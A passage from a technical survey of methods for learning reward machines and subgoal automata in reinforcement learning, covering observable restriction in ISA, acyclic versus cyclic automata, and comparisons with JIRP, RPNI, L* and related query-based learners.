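The number of examples fell by 26% for Coffee and by 44% for each of the other two tasks. These reductions are larger than those from compression (24% for Coffee and 15% for CoffeeMail), probably because restriction removes events that could plausibly have been subgoals.

Restricting the observables saved the most time for VisitABCD, although it cut the number of candidate rules by only 35%, compared with 47% for CoffeeMail and 59% for Coffee. VisitABCD became about 18 times as fast and CoffeeMail about 13 times, a small difference relative to the variation between runs. But the difference in time saved is clear, at 154 seconds for VisitABCD and 17 for CoffeeMail.

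A likely explanation for the gap is that VisitABCD was the hardest search to begin with, and irrelevant events make a long sequence of subgoals especially hard to identify. If a goal trace for VisitABCD also includes one visit each to the coffee machine, the mail and the office, automata for 126 wrong sequences accept it, compared with 14 when those three observables are removed. The size of the examples doesn't explain the gap, because their total number of steps fell by a similar factor in all three tasks, between 2.5 and 2.7.

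Restricting the observables saves search time and interruptions, but the agents learned to complete the tasks about equally well with either set.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ran this comparison only in OfficeWorld. In CraftWorld, GetGem needs five of the eight observables, and dropping the other three would reduce its candidate rules from 833 to 539. It is unknown whether that would have prevented the task's nine timeouts.

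### The earlier experiment

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had already tested restricted sets with the 2019 version of ISA, using 100 grids, a limit of 100 steps per episode and QRM. Restricting the set helped most in CoffeeMail, where the learner needed 46% fewer examples and 92% less time. The 92% matches the time saved in the 2021 result for the same task, even though the two versions differ in symmetry breaking, determinism constraints and compression.

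In the 2019 results, restricting the observables also reduced the number of incomplete examples by 53%, dead-end examples by 42% and goal examples by 27%. With all the observables, CoffeeMail needed 19.1 incomplete examples and 5.5 goal examples on average, so it needed about ten fewer incomplete examples and between one and two fewer goal examples with the restricted set. Most of the reduction came from traces whose main use is to rule out wrong subgoals.

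Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggested that CoffeeMail gained the most because it has several paths to success, and the learner has to discard the irrelevant events on each. The 2021 results make this less convincing as a general explanation, because VisitABCD has only one path and its number of examples fell by the same percentage as CoffeeMail's. Episode length may be part of the reason. The 2021 episodes could last 250 steps, which gave the agent more time to pass irrelevant marks on its way through A, B, C and D. With all the observables, VisitABCD needed 54.9 examples in 2021, compared with 32.5 in 2019.

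### Someone has to know which events matter

In the ablation, the restricted sets were correct because Furelos-Blanco and colleagues already knew the tasks. For Coffee, the set contains exactly the three observables that appear in the finished automaton. The results therefore show how much a perfect choice saves, but a user who is learning an automaton because the task is unclear may not be able to make that choice.

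Choosing the observables is part of writing the specification. A user who knows that VisitABCD requires all four locations only has to find which of the 24 possible orders is correct, and drawing the automaton by hand may be less work than setting up a learner. Coffee leaves more to learn, because a user who easily guesses that location A is irrelevant to delivering coffee could still easily forget the separate edge for a coffee machine in the office.

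A user can also drop only the observables that are certainly irrelevant and keep the doubtful ones. At κ = 1, each extra observable adds 12 candidate rules for Coffee and 40 for each of the two six-state tasks. Learning may also take more examples, but the learner can still find the right automaton. If the user drops an observable that the task needs, the right automaton is no longer in the hypothesis space.

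### What happens when a needed observable is missing

Suppose a user forgets the mail when choosing the observables for CoffeeMail. ISA could then fail as follows:

1. The agent collects coffee, then mail, and goes to the office. The goal trace ⟨{coffee}, {mail}, {office}⟩ becomes ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩.
2. After a few incomplete traces, the learner returns an automaton for "coffee, then office". It fits every stored trace.
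3. The agent delivers coffee without the mail. The automaton enters uA, but the task is still going on, so ISA stores the incomplete trace ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩.
4. This contradicts the stored goal trace. As with "visit A, leave and return" under compression, ISA then keeps adding states until it reaches the time limit.

The agent may never reach step 3. If the mail lies in the only doorway to the office on every training grid, the agent always collects it on the way, so the automaton for "coffee, then office" works on those grids and nothing reveals that it is wrong. On a grid with the mail in a corner, the automaton would reward a delivery without the mail.

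Omitting other observables causes the same kind of conflict. In each row of the next table, two traces of different kinds become identical after restriction and compression.

| Task | Missing observable | Goal or dead-end trace | Incomplete trace | Both become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoffeeMail | mail | ⟨{coffee}, {mail}, {office}⟩ | ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ | ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ |
| VisitABCD | B | ⟨{A}, {B}, {C}, {D}⟩ | ⟨{A}, {C}, {D}⟩ | ⟨{A}, {C}, {D}⟩ |
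| Coffee | decoration | ⟨{coffee}, {decoration}⟩ | ⟨{coffee}⟩ | ⟨{coffee}⟩ |
| Visit A, leave and return | corridor | ⟨{A}, {corridor}, {A}⟩ | ⟨{A}⟩ | ⟨{A}⟩ |

For the task in the last row, a correct automaton has one edge from u0 to u1 and another from u1 to uA, both labelled "A", so "corridor" appears in none of its formulas. The observable is still necessary because without it, compression would merge the two visits to A. It is therefore not safe to drop an observable just because it appears in no formula of the finished automaton.

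### Restricting the input to possible causes

In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, by Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), the user has less to specify because the learner receives every observable that could matter and identifies the ones that do. The automaton it learns tracks whether some sequence of events has permanently changed how the environment responds to the agent's actions, rather than describing a reward.

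In the genetic therapy environment, the agent moves on a 5 by 5 grid with four gene sites, G1 to G4, and a medicine cell. A patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited G1, G2, G1 and G4 in that order, with other visits allowed in between. After that, they tend to improve. The agent cannot observe this change directly, but symptoms can get worse only before it, and a recovery without medicine can happen only after it.

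The automaton reads only which of the five special cells the agent is on. Changes in the symptoms are not part of its input, because they cannot cause the switch. The method still uses these changes as evidence, requiring the automaton to reject the trace up to any step where the symptoms increase and to accept the trace up to any step where they fall without medicine.

This leaves six input symbols, one for each special cell and one for all the others. If the input also included the two symptom events, each of these symbols could occur with an increase, with a recovery or with neither, for up to 18 symbols. Corazza and colleagues use a SAT solver, and their formula has one variable for each combination of a state, a symbol and a next state. This task needs five states, so the formula has 150 of these variables instead of up to 450. An extra observable can enlarge this encoding more than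 ISA's, because it can double the number of symbols, whereas in ISA it adds two rules per possible edge.

The user can also declare that a symbol never changes the automaton's state. The method then deletes the symbol from the traces before the search and adds a loop for it to every state afterwards. In genetic therapy, the user declares this for the ordinary-cell symbol, which has the same effect as ISA's deletion of empty observations.

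Making this optional helps in the second environment. The agent controls the traffic lights on a road with three intersections and, at each step, either holds the red light in place or advances it to the next intersection. Three hold-advance pairs in a row attract more traffic to the road and cause congestion. The only observable is "advance", so a hold produces an empty observation. ISA's compression would reduce the pattern ⟨{}, {advance}, {}, {advance}, {}, {advance}⟩ to ⟨{advance}⟩. Corazza and colleagues declare no symbol in this environment, so the holds stay in the traces.

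In genetic therapy, the learner still had to rule out G3 and the medicine cell as parts of the cause, and it did so in all 50 runs. On average, the method collected 75.3 counterexample episodes per run and learned a new automaton 2.2 times. For traffic, the averages were 35.2 and 4.6. Relearning was infrequent partly because the method collects counterexamples in batches. Corazza and colleagues did not test the method without the restricted input or the declared symbol, so these figures don't show how much either one helped.

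### Leaving the selection to a program

When given all eight observables, ISA already selects among them itself. ILASP looks for the shortest set of rules, so it should leave the mail out of a Coffee automaton once the examples have ruled out the simpler formulas that use it. The 2021 comparison can be read as showing that this selection takes 0.1 seconds and 2.3 examples for Coffee, but 154 seconds and 24 examples for VisitABCD.

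Furelos-Blanco and colleagues proposed a way to make the search easier without asking the user which events matter. ISA could replace an older, longer counterexample when a new one makes it unnecessary. For example, it could replace a Coffee trace that includes the mail and location B with one that contains only coffee and the office. The learner would then search over shorter traces with fewer irrelevant events, although the number of candidate rules would stay the same. They left this idea to future work, along with discovering the observables, for example from the positions of objects in images.

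Toro Icarte and colleagues' LRM builds its set of observables from the traces. The agent acts at random for a fixed number of steps, and LRM collects every event that occurred. It can add others if they occur later. When two events happen at the same step, LRM treats the combination as a single new observable, so coffee in the office would be a separate event from coffee alone. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that ISA could obtain its observables in the same way, but this would leave out only events that never occur. Every OfficeWorld grid contains all eight kinds of mark, so an agent that explored long enough would still end up with the full set.

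## Acyclic automata and tasks that need cycles

Apart from one comparison of symmetry breaking, all the ISA learning times given so far come from searches for acyclic automata, which can stay in a state but never return to one they have left. Acyclic automata suit Coffee, CoffeeMail and VisitABCD because the agent never loses progress in these tasks. Once it has coffee, it keeps it until the episode ends. If it could drop the coffee, the automaton would have to return to the "no coffee" state.

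### How ISA forbids cycles

ISA adds three rules to the learning task:

```
path(X,Y) :- edge(X,Y,_).
path(X,Y) :- edge(X,Z,_), path(Z,Y).
:- path(X,Y), path(Y,X).
```

The first two rules define a path as one edge or several edges in a row. The third rule excludes every automaton in which two states can reach each other. An automaton can still stay in a state, because that requires no edge.

The list of candidate rules stays the same, but fewer combinations are valid. In Coffee, every automaton needs an edge from u0 to u1, so it cannot have one from u1 to u0. This leaves five pairs of states instead of six, and the number of possible automata falls from about 8 × 10²² to about 10¹⁹. In a six-state automaton with κ = 1, at most 14 of the 20 possible edges can exist together, because two non-terminal states can be connected in only one direction.

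Forbidding cycles can also save examples. Suppose the task is "visit A, then B, then C", and ISA has stored one goal trace, ⟨{A}, {B}, {C}⟩, and three incomplete traces, ⟨{A}, {B}⟩, ⟨{A}, {C}⟩ and ⟨{B}, {A}, {C}⟩. No acyclic automaton with two non-terminal states fits all four, so ISA adds a third state and learns the correct chain. With cycles, two non-terminal states are enough to fit these traces:

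- from u0 to u1 at B
- from u1 to uA at C
- from u1 back to u0 at A

This automaton describes a different task, "visit B, then C, with no visit to A in between". ISA returns it because ISA tries smaller automata first. To rule it out, ISA needs another counterexample, such as ⟨{B}, {C}⟩.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured both effects in 2021, with compressed traces and all eight observables.

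| Task | Time, acyclic (s) | Time, cyclic (s) | Examples, acyclic | Examples, cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.4 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| CoffeeMail | 18.9 | 774.7 | 29.0 | 33.8 |
| VisitABCD | 163.2 | 1,961.7 | 54.9 | 81.0 |

With cycles, learning took about 41 times as long for CoffeeMail and 12 times as long for VisitABCD. These ratios are rough, because the standard errors of the average times with cycles are more than half the averages. VisitABCD also required more examples, and that increase is much clearer. The average length of the examples hardly changed, so longer traces cannot explain the slowdown.

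### CoffeeDrop

To test tasks that need cycles, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues changed what decorations do. In CoffeeDrop, an agent that steps on a decoration while carrying coffee drops it and has to fetch another. The episode continues, so the task has no failures and its automaton has no rejecting state. Three states are enough:

```
        coffee ∧ ¬office               office
  u0 ─────────────────────▶ u1 ─────────────────▶ uA

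       decoration ∧ ¬office
  u0 ◀───────────────────── u1

                  coffee ∧ office
  u0 ───────────────────────────────────────────▶ uA
```

On the trace ⟨{coffee}, {decoration}, {coffee}, {office}⟩, this automaton moves from u0 to u1, back to u0, to u1 again and then to uA. If the agent goes to the office straight after dropping the coffee, the automaton stays in u0.

An acyclic automaton cannot go back to u0, so it needs new states after every drop. Suppose it classifies every trace with at most k drops correctly. Let the agent alternate between a coffee machine and a decoration until it has picked up coffee k + 1 times and dropped it k times:

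1. The trace has 2k + 1 observations. Counting the start, there are 2k + 2 moments at which the automaton is in some state.
2. The agent has coffee at every second moment. Going to the office would complete the task at those moments and not at the others, so the automaton must be in different states at any two consecutive moments.
3. An acyclic automaton never returns to a state it has left, so all 2k + 2 states are different. The task is still going on, so none of them is uA.

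The automaton therefore needs at least 2(k + 1) non-terminal states, and a chain of that length is enough.

| Drops covered | Non-terminal states | Candidate rules (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 68 |
| 1 | 4 | 272 |
| 2 | 6 | 612 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,088 |

The cyclic automaton covers any number of drops with 68 candidate rules. An acyclic one that covers two drops needs 612, as many as MakeBed, which sometimes timed out. Even though the task stays the same, the size of the acyclic automaton depends on the largest number of drops in any trace that ISA has stored.

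The same alternating sequence proves that no acyclic automaton is correct for all traces. An acyclic automaton has finitely many states and cannot return to a state it has left, so if the agent alternates for long enough, the automaton must settle in one state. From then on, it is in that state whether or not the agent has coffee, so it gives the observation {office} the same verdict in both cases, and that verdict is wrong in one of them.

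The proof assumes that traces can be arbitrarily long. With a limit of 250 steps, the agent can drop the coffee at most 125 times, so an acyclic automaton with 252 non-terminal states could cover every episode. This construction has no practical value, because ISA already has difficulty learning automata with eight states.

### What happened when ISA searched without cycles

The search for acyclic automata succeeded in 10 of 20 runs for CoffeeDrop and 2 of 20 for CoffeeMailDrop, where the agent must deliver both items but drops only the coffee. The other runs presumably reached the two-hour limit. When cycles were allowed, every run found an automaton, taking an average of 0.6 seconds for CoffeeDrop and 312.2 seconds for CoffeeMailDrop.

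CoffeeMailDrop is harder without cycles because the automaton must track the mail as well as the drops, which takes 4(k + 1) non-terminal states for k drops. Covering one drop requires 1,088 candidate rules, more than the 833 for GetGem. With cycles, CoffeeMailDrop was faster to learn than CoffeeMail (774.7 seconds), which Furelos-Blanco and colleagues attribute to its automaton having no rejecting state.

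The ten successful acyclic runs for CoffeeDrop took 13.9 seconds and 15.0 examples on average, compared with 9.9 examples for the cyclic runs. These ten automata fit every stored trace, but by the proof above each of them must fail on some longer trace. How it fails depends on where its chain ends:

- If the last state means "has coffee", the automaton ignores the next drop and gives a reward when the agent arrives at the office with nothing.
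- If the last state means "dropped the coffee", the automaton has no edge for picking up another one, so it ignores a real delivery.

ISA would treat either mistake as a counterexample, but only once the agent produces a trace that shows it. Dropping coffee delays the reward, so a trained agent avoids decorations and seldom drops the coffee many times in one episode. The automaton can therefore look finished at the end of training and fail later, for example on a robot that sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell.

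### R-trivial languages

In *Languages of R-trivial Monoids* (1980), Brzozowski and Fich showed that acyclic automata, whose only loops lead from a state to itself, recognise exactly the R-trivial languages.

Two sequences are equivalent for a language if replacing one with the other inside any longer sequence never changes whether the longer sequence belongs to the language. A language is R-trivial if any two sequences x and y are equivalent whenever some extension of x is equivalent to y and some extension of y is equivalent to x.

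The goal traces of CoffeeDrop fail this test. Let x be "coffee" and y be "coffee, decoration". Appending a decoration to x gives y. Appending coffee to y gives "coffee, decoration, coffee", which is equivalent to x because the agent has coffee after both traces. But x and y are not equivalent, since going to the office next completes the task only after x.

*Complexity of Universality and Related Problems for Partially Ordered NFAs* (2016) gives another characterisation from Brzozowski and Fich, based on patterns. An R-trivial language is a finite union of patterns of the form

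Σ₁\* a₁ Σ₂\* a₂ … Σₘ\* aₘ Σₘ₊₁\*

Each Σᵢ\* stands for any number of events from the set Σᵢ, and the event aᵢ must not belong to Σᵢ. The automaton stays in a state during the events in Σᵢ and leaves at aᵢ. If we leave out failures and assume one event at a time, Coffee has the pattern "anything except coffee, then coffee, then anything except the office, then the office, then anything". The natural pattern for CoffeeDrop starts with "anything, then coffee", because earlier coffees may have been dropped. This pattern violates the condition because "anything" includes coffee.

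The theorem also implies that a larger automaton cannot avoid the cycle. A language is R-trivial exactly when its smallest automaton has no cycles except self-loops. If the smallest automaton for a task contains a longer cycle, every larger automaton for that task does too, so adding states can only postpone the failure.

According to *Syntactic Complexity of R- and J-Trivial Regular Languages* (2012), an equivalent condition is that the states can be ordered so that no sequence of events moves the automaton to an earlier state. The 2019 version of ISA relied on such an order to break symmetries.

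### Tasks that never end

Patrolling A, B, C and D forever also needs a cycle, but allowing cycles in ISA is not enough to express this task. A subgoal automaton gives only one reward, so the patrol needs a reward machine with no accepting state.

A reward machine without cycles cannot express the patrol, for much the same reason as in CoffeeDrop. As the agent repeats its rounds, the machine eventually settles in one state, and after that the reward depends only on the current event. If the machine gives 1 for D in that state, the agent can earn it by going back and forth between C and D. If it gives 0, further rounds earn nothing.

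Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a continuing task in 2020 with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, for a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for using large forces. They compared two ways of using a handwritten machine:

- CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines) updates the policy for every machine state after each step, as QRM does, but with one network for all the states. It completed nine laps on average.
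- HRM (hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines) learns an option for each edge, much like ISA's HRL. It completed about six laps, because each option ran at full speed towards its target and overshot before turning around.

On a second task, a one-way run past four points to a fifth, HRM did best and reached the end in under 90 steps. In these two tasks, training each edge separately hurt the robot's performance more when it had to turn around at each target.

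Some learners can infer machines for continuing tasks. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* uses the four-room patrol as its running example, and Shehab and colleagues tested their 2026 method on a patrol of A, B, C and D in a 4 by 4 grid where the robot sometimes slips. With ISA, a designer could treat one lap as an episode, learn the automaton for VisitABCD, and redirect the edge at D from uA to u0 by hand. That edge would also need a reward of 1.

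### When to allow cycles

A task generally needs a cycle if an event can return the agent to an earlier stage, from which it can make the same progress again. Examples include dropping an item, a door closing again, a battery running down, and entering a wrong digit in a code that must then be restarted. Breaking a decoration in Coffee doesn't require a cycle because it ends the episode. A loss that can happen only a fixed number of times doesn't strictly require one either. If the building had only two cups of coffee, an automaton that covers two drops would be enough for CoffeeDrop.

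When it is unclear whether a small task needs cycles, allowing them from the start adds little time (0.1 seconds in Coffee). For six-state tasks, allowing cycles unnecessarily added about 13 minutes for CoffeeMail and 30 minutes for VisitABCD on average, while forbidding them in CoffeeMailDrop, which needs them, left 18 of 20 runs without an automaton.

An initial search restricted to acyclic automata returns only automata that fit the stored traces, and if the task is R-trivial and κ is high enough, the hypothesis space contains a correct automaton. But the result is guaranteed to have the fewest states only among acyclic automata, and a good fit doesn't show that the task doesn't need cycles.

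A timeout doesn't show that the task needs cycles either, since GetGem timed out without needing any. ILASP will never prove that acyclic automata of every size fail, because an acyclic tree with one state for each distinct trace prefix fits any finite set of consistent traces if κ is high enough. ISA therefore keeps adding states, with no clear signal to stop.

A better warning sign is a chain whose labels repeat, such as coffee, decoration, coffee, decoration. The designer can also test the finished automaton on a trace in which the agent undoes progress more often than in any stored trace.

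ISA could instead try both acyclic and cyclic automata at each size before adding a state. It would then find the three-state automaton for CoffeeDrop early and still guarantee the fewest states. However, it would lose much of the saving on tasks without cycles, because it would also have to rule out every cyclic automaton that is too small, like the one in the "A, then B, then C" example.

Cycles can also cause a problem after the search. Prob-IRM, the method for noisy labels in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, creates extra training examples by listing every path from u0 to uA and uR in its current machine. The automaton for a version of VisitABCD in which A can share a cell with B, and C with D, has four paths to uA. The CoffeeDrop automaton has infinitely many because the agent can drop the coffee any number of times, so Prob-IRM would need a limit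 on path length.

Reward shaping does not have this problem. With longest-path shaping and γ = 0.99, the agent in CoffeeDrop gains 0.98 when it picks up coffee and loses 1.01 when it drops the coffee, so it cannot gain by repeating the two actions.

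## Other learning algorithms and what each assumes

ISA learns from traces marked as goal, dead-end or incomplete, and returns a smallest automaton that fits all of them. Other methods learn from sequences of rewards, from sequences that the agent tries to reproduce on request, or from what the agent observes next. Some are much faster than exact search because they don't require the automaton to be as small as possible.

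### Satisfiability solving

Xu and colleagues' JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies) alternates between acting and relearning, as ISA does, but its traces record the reward after every observation instead of how the episode ended. In the Coffee task, delivering coffee could give the trace ⟨coffee/0, office/1⟩, and visiting the office without coffee gives ⟨office/0⟩. An episode is a counterexample if the machine outputs different rewards from those the agent received.

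After a fixed number of episodes (30 or 100 in the experiments), JIRP adds any new counterexamples to the stored ones and learns a new machine:

1. Set the number of states, k, to 1.
2. Write a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when some reward machine with k states reproduces all the stored rewards.
3. Run a SAT solver on the formula. If it finds values that satisfy the formula, they describe the machine.
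4. If no such values exist, increase k by one and go back to step 2.

With the two traces above, one state is not enough, because the office would have to give both 0 and 1. Two states are.

Like ISA's iterative deepening, this search returns a machine with the fewest states. It needs no edge limit, because any number of observations may lead from one state to another, so "visit A or B" causes no difficulty. However, JIRP treats each whole observation as a separate symbol, so the traces determine nothing about an observation that doesn't occur in them. In ISA, by contrast, the formula coffee ∧ ¬office covers 64 of the 256 possible sets of eight observables, including sets the agent has never observed.

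Two states are also enough for the full Coffee task, where ISA's automaton has four. The episode ends after a delivery or a broken decoration, so no further rewards follow and the machine needs no separate states for success and failure. But someone reading the smaller machine cannot tell that breaking a decoration ends the task.

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP almost surely converges to an optimal policy in the limit if an episode has at least

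2^(|M| + 1) × (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine. For a grid with 108 cells and a two-state machine, this is about 2 × 10³³ steps. The experiments on a grid of that size used 1,000. JIRP may well succeed with far shorter episodes, but the proof doesn't cover them.

The experiments also differ from the proof in the learning algorithm they use. Xu and colleagues found that SAT solving does not scale to large problems, so they used RPNI, a faster algorithm that the guarantee does not cover. The two baselines were Q-learning with an added, unordered list of the events that had already occurred, and a hierarchical method with one subtask per event.

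| Environment | JIRP with RPNI | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Car with right-of-way rules | optimal within 100,000 steps | near zero for up to 2 million steps |
| Office grid | optimal within 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-like grid | optimal within 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* also uses a SAT solver, but it learns the reward machine from an expert's policy instead of from rewards.

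### Merging the states of a tree

RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which Oncina and García published in 1992, starts from an automaton that is far too large and shrinks it. Xu and colleagues adapted it to rewards. Suppose the agent has collected four traces:

- ⟨coffee/0, office/1⟩
- ⟨office/0, coffee/0, office/1⟩
- ⟨coffee/0, coffee/0, office/1⟩
- ⟨mail/0, office/0⟩

The algorithm first builds a prefix tree, with one state for every distinct beginning of a trace. Here the tree has ten states, including the start. It reproduces all the rewards but has no transitions for any other sequence. The algorithm then works outwards from the start, trying to merge each state with one it has already kept. A merge fails if the same observation would then give two different rewards.

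| State reached after | Merge with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | start | fails: the office gives 1 after coffee but 0 at the start |
| office | start | succeeds, and forces "office, coffee" to merge with "coffee" |
| mail | start | succeeds |
| coffee, office | start | succeeds, because no trace continues from there |
| coffee, coffee | start | fails: the office gives 1 here but 0 at the start |
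| coffee, coffee | coffee | succeeds |

Two states remain, "no coffee" and "has coffee". A delivery gives 1 and leads back to the start.

None of the four traces contains mail after coffee, so the machine has no transition for it. The adapted RPNI sends every missing transition to an extra state with a fixed output. If that output is 0, an agent that picks up coffee and then passes the mail gets no reward from the machine for its delivery. The learner needs a counterexample to correct the error. ISA's automaton stays in its current state when no formula is true, so it handles this case correctly without needing a trace that contains it.

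The result also depends heavily on the early merges. Without the trace ⟨office/0, coffee/0, office/1⟩, the algorithm can merge the state after "coffee" with the start state. The final machine then gives a reward at the office unless the agent has come straight from the mail. This machine fits the other three traces and has two states, so an exact search for the smallest machine could also return it. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, warn that any wrong merge can change the final automaton dramatically, and that early ones do the most damage.

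EDSM (evidence-driven state merging) reduces this risk by starting with the merges that have the most evidence. In the four-trace example, merging "office" with the start matches two pairs of equal rewards, one for coffee and one for the office after it. Merging "coffee, office" with the start matches none, so EDSM would leave that merge until later.

State merging takes time polynomial in the total length of the traces, while the known exact methods can take exponential time. However, state merging may produce a larger automaton than necessary. In *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning*, Hosseinkhani and Leucker (2025) describe RPNI as efficient in practice but say that it does not, in general, produce a minimal automaton.

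### Learning by queries

ISA, JIRP and state merging all work with whatever traces the agent happens to produce. L*, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1987, chooses the sequences itself. It uses two kinds of query:

- A membership query is a single sequence. The answer is yes if the target automaton accepts the sequence, and no otherwise.
- An equivalence query is a complete automaton. The answer is either that it is correct or a counterexample.

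L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a beginning and each column for a continuation, and the entry is the answer for the two joined together. Suppose the target accepts every sequence in which the agent has delivered coffee, and the only events are coffee and office. L* proceeds as follows:

1. The table starts with one column, for the empty continuation. The answers for the empty sequence, "coffee" and "office" are all no, so the first automaton has one state and accepts nothing.
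2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "coffee, office". L* adds it and its beginnings to the table, together with their extensions by one event.
3. The rows for the empty sequence and "coffee" are still equal. But adding "office" to each gives no in one case and yes in the other, so they cannot be the same state. L* adds a column for the continuation "office".

| Beginning | then nothing | then office |
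|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no |
| coffee | no | yes |
| coffee, office | yes | yes |
| office | no | no |
| coffee, coffee | no | yes |
| coffee, office, coffee | yes | yes |
| coffee, office, office | yes | yes |

The table now has three different rows, and each becomes a state: no coffee, has coffee, and delivered. The last four rows show where the transitions lead. For example, the row for "coffee, coffee" equals the row for "coffee", so a second coffee changes nothing. The next equivalence query confirms the automaton.

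L* always finds the smallest correct automaton, and the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. Gold's hardness result does not apply to L*, because it is about learning from sequences the learner did not choose.

### The agent as the source of answers

In reinforcement learning, no teacher answers the queries, so the agent has to find the answers by acting. It can easily replace an equivalence query by training with the current automaton until an episode contradicts it, much as in ISA's loop. A membership query is harder to replace because the agent has to reproduce a particular sequence of observations.

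Gaon and Brafman's agent performs the actions in the queried sequence. If the environment departs from the sequence, the agent continues the episode as ordinary exploration and tries again in the next one. After a fixed number of failures, it records the answer as no.

One experiment compared L* and EDSM on a bandit problem, in which the agent only chooses among several arms and rewards depend on the order of its choices. One reward, for example, required choosing arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. The agent can replay any sequence of arms exactly, and L* did much better than EDSM.

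The second environment was a 5 by 5 grid where a robot cleans stains and collects fruit. Each move goes in the intended direction only 60% of the time, so a query with ten moves has about a 0.6% chance of going as planned and takes about 165 attempts on average. When the robot earned a reward for picking fruit after cleaning all the stains, L* made little progress, and with one of the two reinforcement learning algorithms tested, it produced a large automaton that overfitted the map. EDSM came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps. But when the reward depended only on the last few actions (two moves to the right, then picking a fruit), L* reached the optimal policy and EDSM got stuck.

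Overfitting to the map is a particular risk for Gaon and Brafman's automata because they read the environment's states and the agent's actions. The user doesn't have to write a labelling function, but the automaton has many more input symbols than it would with ISA's observables.

Learning with L* has been proved to converge to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes that the agent keeps trying until it has answered every membership query. The accompanying implementation gives up after a fixed number of attempts, so the proof does not cover it.

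A wrong answer can produce a misleading automaton. Suppose the agent fails to reproduce "coffee, coffee, office" and records "no". The row for "coffee, coffee" becomes "no, no", the same as the row for the empty sequence. In the resulting automaton, a second coffee cancels the first, so an agent that bumps into a wall at the coffee machine loses credit for the coffee it already has.

Some sequences cannot occur in any episode. The table above uses the answers for eleven sequences, four of which continue past the delivery that ends a Coffee episode. Recording "no" for these four is harmless here because no episode reaches that part of the automaton.

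### Rewarding the agent for answering

*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents AFRAI-RL, a method that trains the agent to answer membership queries. It turns each query into a small chain-shaped automaton that gives a reward of 1 whenever the next event in the queried sequence occurs. The agent learns separate Q-values for answering queries and for the task.

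Each query in AFRAI-RL combines a sequence of observations with a sequence of rewards. There are three ways to settle it:

- The agent produces the observations and receives the rewards in the query. The answer is yes.
- The agent receives different rewards for the same observations. The answer is no.
- The agent has not produced the sequence after 500 episodes. The answer is provisionally no.

AFRAI-RL keeps a list of the sequences it answered provisionally. If one of these turns up later, the method changes the answer to yes and rechecks the whole table. In the coffee example, this would restore the correct row for "coffee, coffee" once the agent happened to bump into the wall and then complete the delivery. This correction step also allows Xu and colleagues to prove convergence, under the same condition on episode length as for JIRP.

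AFRAI-RL was compared with a version of JIRP that uses a SAT solver, with LRM (a method that learns machines for prediction), and with PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. PPO received a history of past states as input. In the office grid, where the agent sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell, the tasks were sequences of visits to three locations.

| Task | AFRAI-RL | JIRP with SAT | Training limit |
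|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, a, c | 0.2 million steps | did not converge | 1 million |
| b, c, a, repeated | 1.8 million | did not converge | 2 million |
| c, b, a, b, c, a | 4.0 million | 4.5 million | 6 million |
| Make a hammer (five steps) | 0.19 million | did not converge | 0.4 million |
| Make a spear (five steps) | 0.17 million | did not converge | 0.25 million |

These figures are the average number of steps needed to reach an optimal policy over ten runs. LRM and PPO did not converge on any of the five tasks. Xu and colleagues say their method converged "88.8% faster" on the task where its lead was smallest, but 4.0 million steps is only 11% fewer than 4.5 million. LRM's failures are weak evidence against it, because it is meant for tasks in which the agent cannot see everything that matters.

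This comparison did not include ISA, which would avoid unanswerable queries because it never needs a particular sequence. But ISA cannot request a trace that would resolve an uncertainty, so the uncertainty remains until the agent produces such a trace.

### Queries without an answer

*An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) allows queries to be answered with "don't care" as well as yes or no. The algorithm looks for the smallest automaton that accepts every sequence answered yes and rejects every sequence answered no. The automaton may accept or reject the "don't care" sequences.

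The algorithm stores the answers in a prefix tree. Two tree states are "apart" if some continuation has the answer yes from one and no from the other, so they can never be the same automaton state. The automaton therefore needs at least as many states as any group of tree states that are all apart from one another. Once membership queries of this kind run out, a solver searches for an automaton of the current size that agrees with all the yes and no answers. If none exists, the algorithm increases the size by one. Otherwise, it tests the automaton and adds any counterexample to the tree.

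The algorithm solved 1,805 of 1,900 problems based on random automata with 4 to 23 states, with a limit of 200 seconds per problem. An earlier algorithm that also allows "don't care" answers solved 1,073. The solver accounted for over 95% of the running time on most problems. L* also loses its polynomial bound when "don't care" answers are allowed, so the number of queries can grow exponentially in the worst case.

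Laumen and colleagues did not test the algorithm with a reinforcement learning agent. It would suit sequences that continue after the end of an episode, since the answers to those don't matter. But the answer does matter for a sequence that the agent merely failed to reproduce, and the agent may discover that answer later, so the algorithm would still need a correction step like the one in AFRAI-RL.

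### When matching the rewards leaves out memory

So far, the goal has been to find the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards. This makes sense when the agent can observe everything it needs except the stage of the task, as in OfficeWorld, where it knows its position. If the agent sees less, it may also need to remember facts that don't affect the reward directly.

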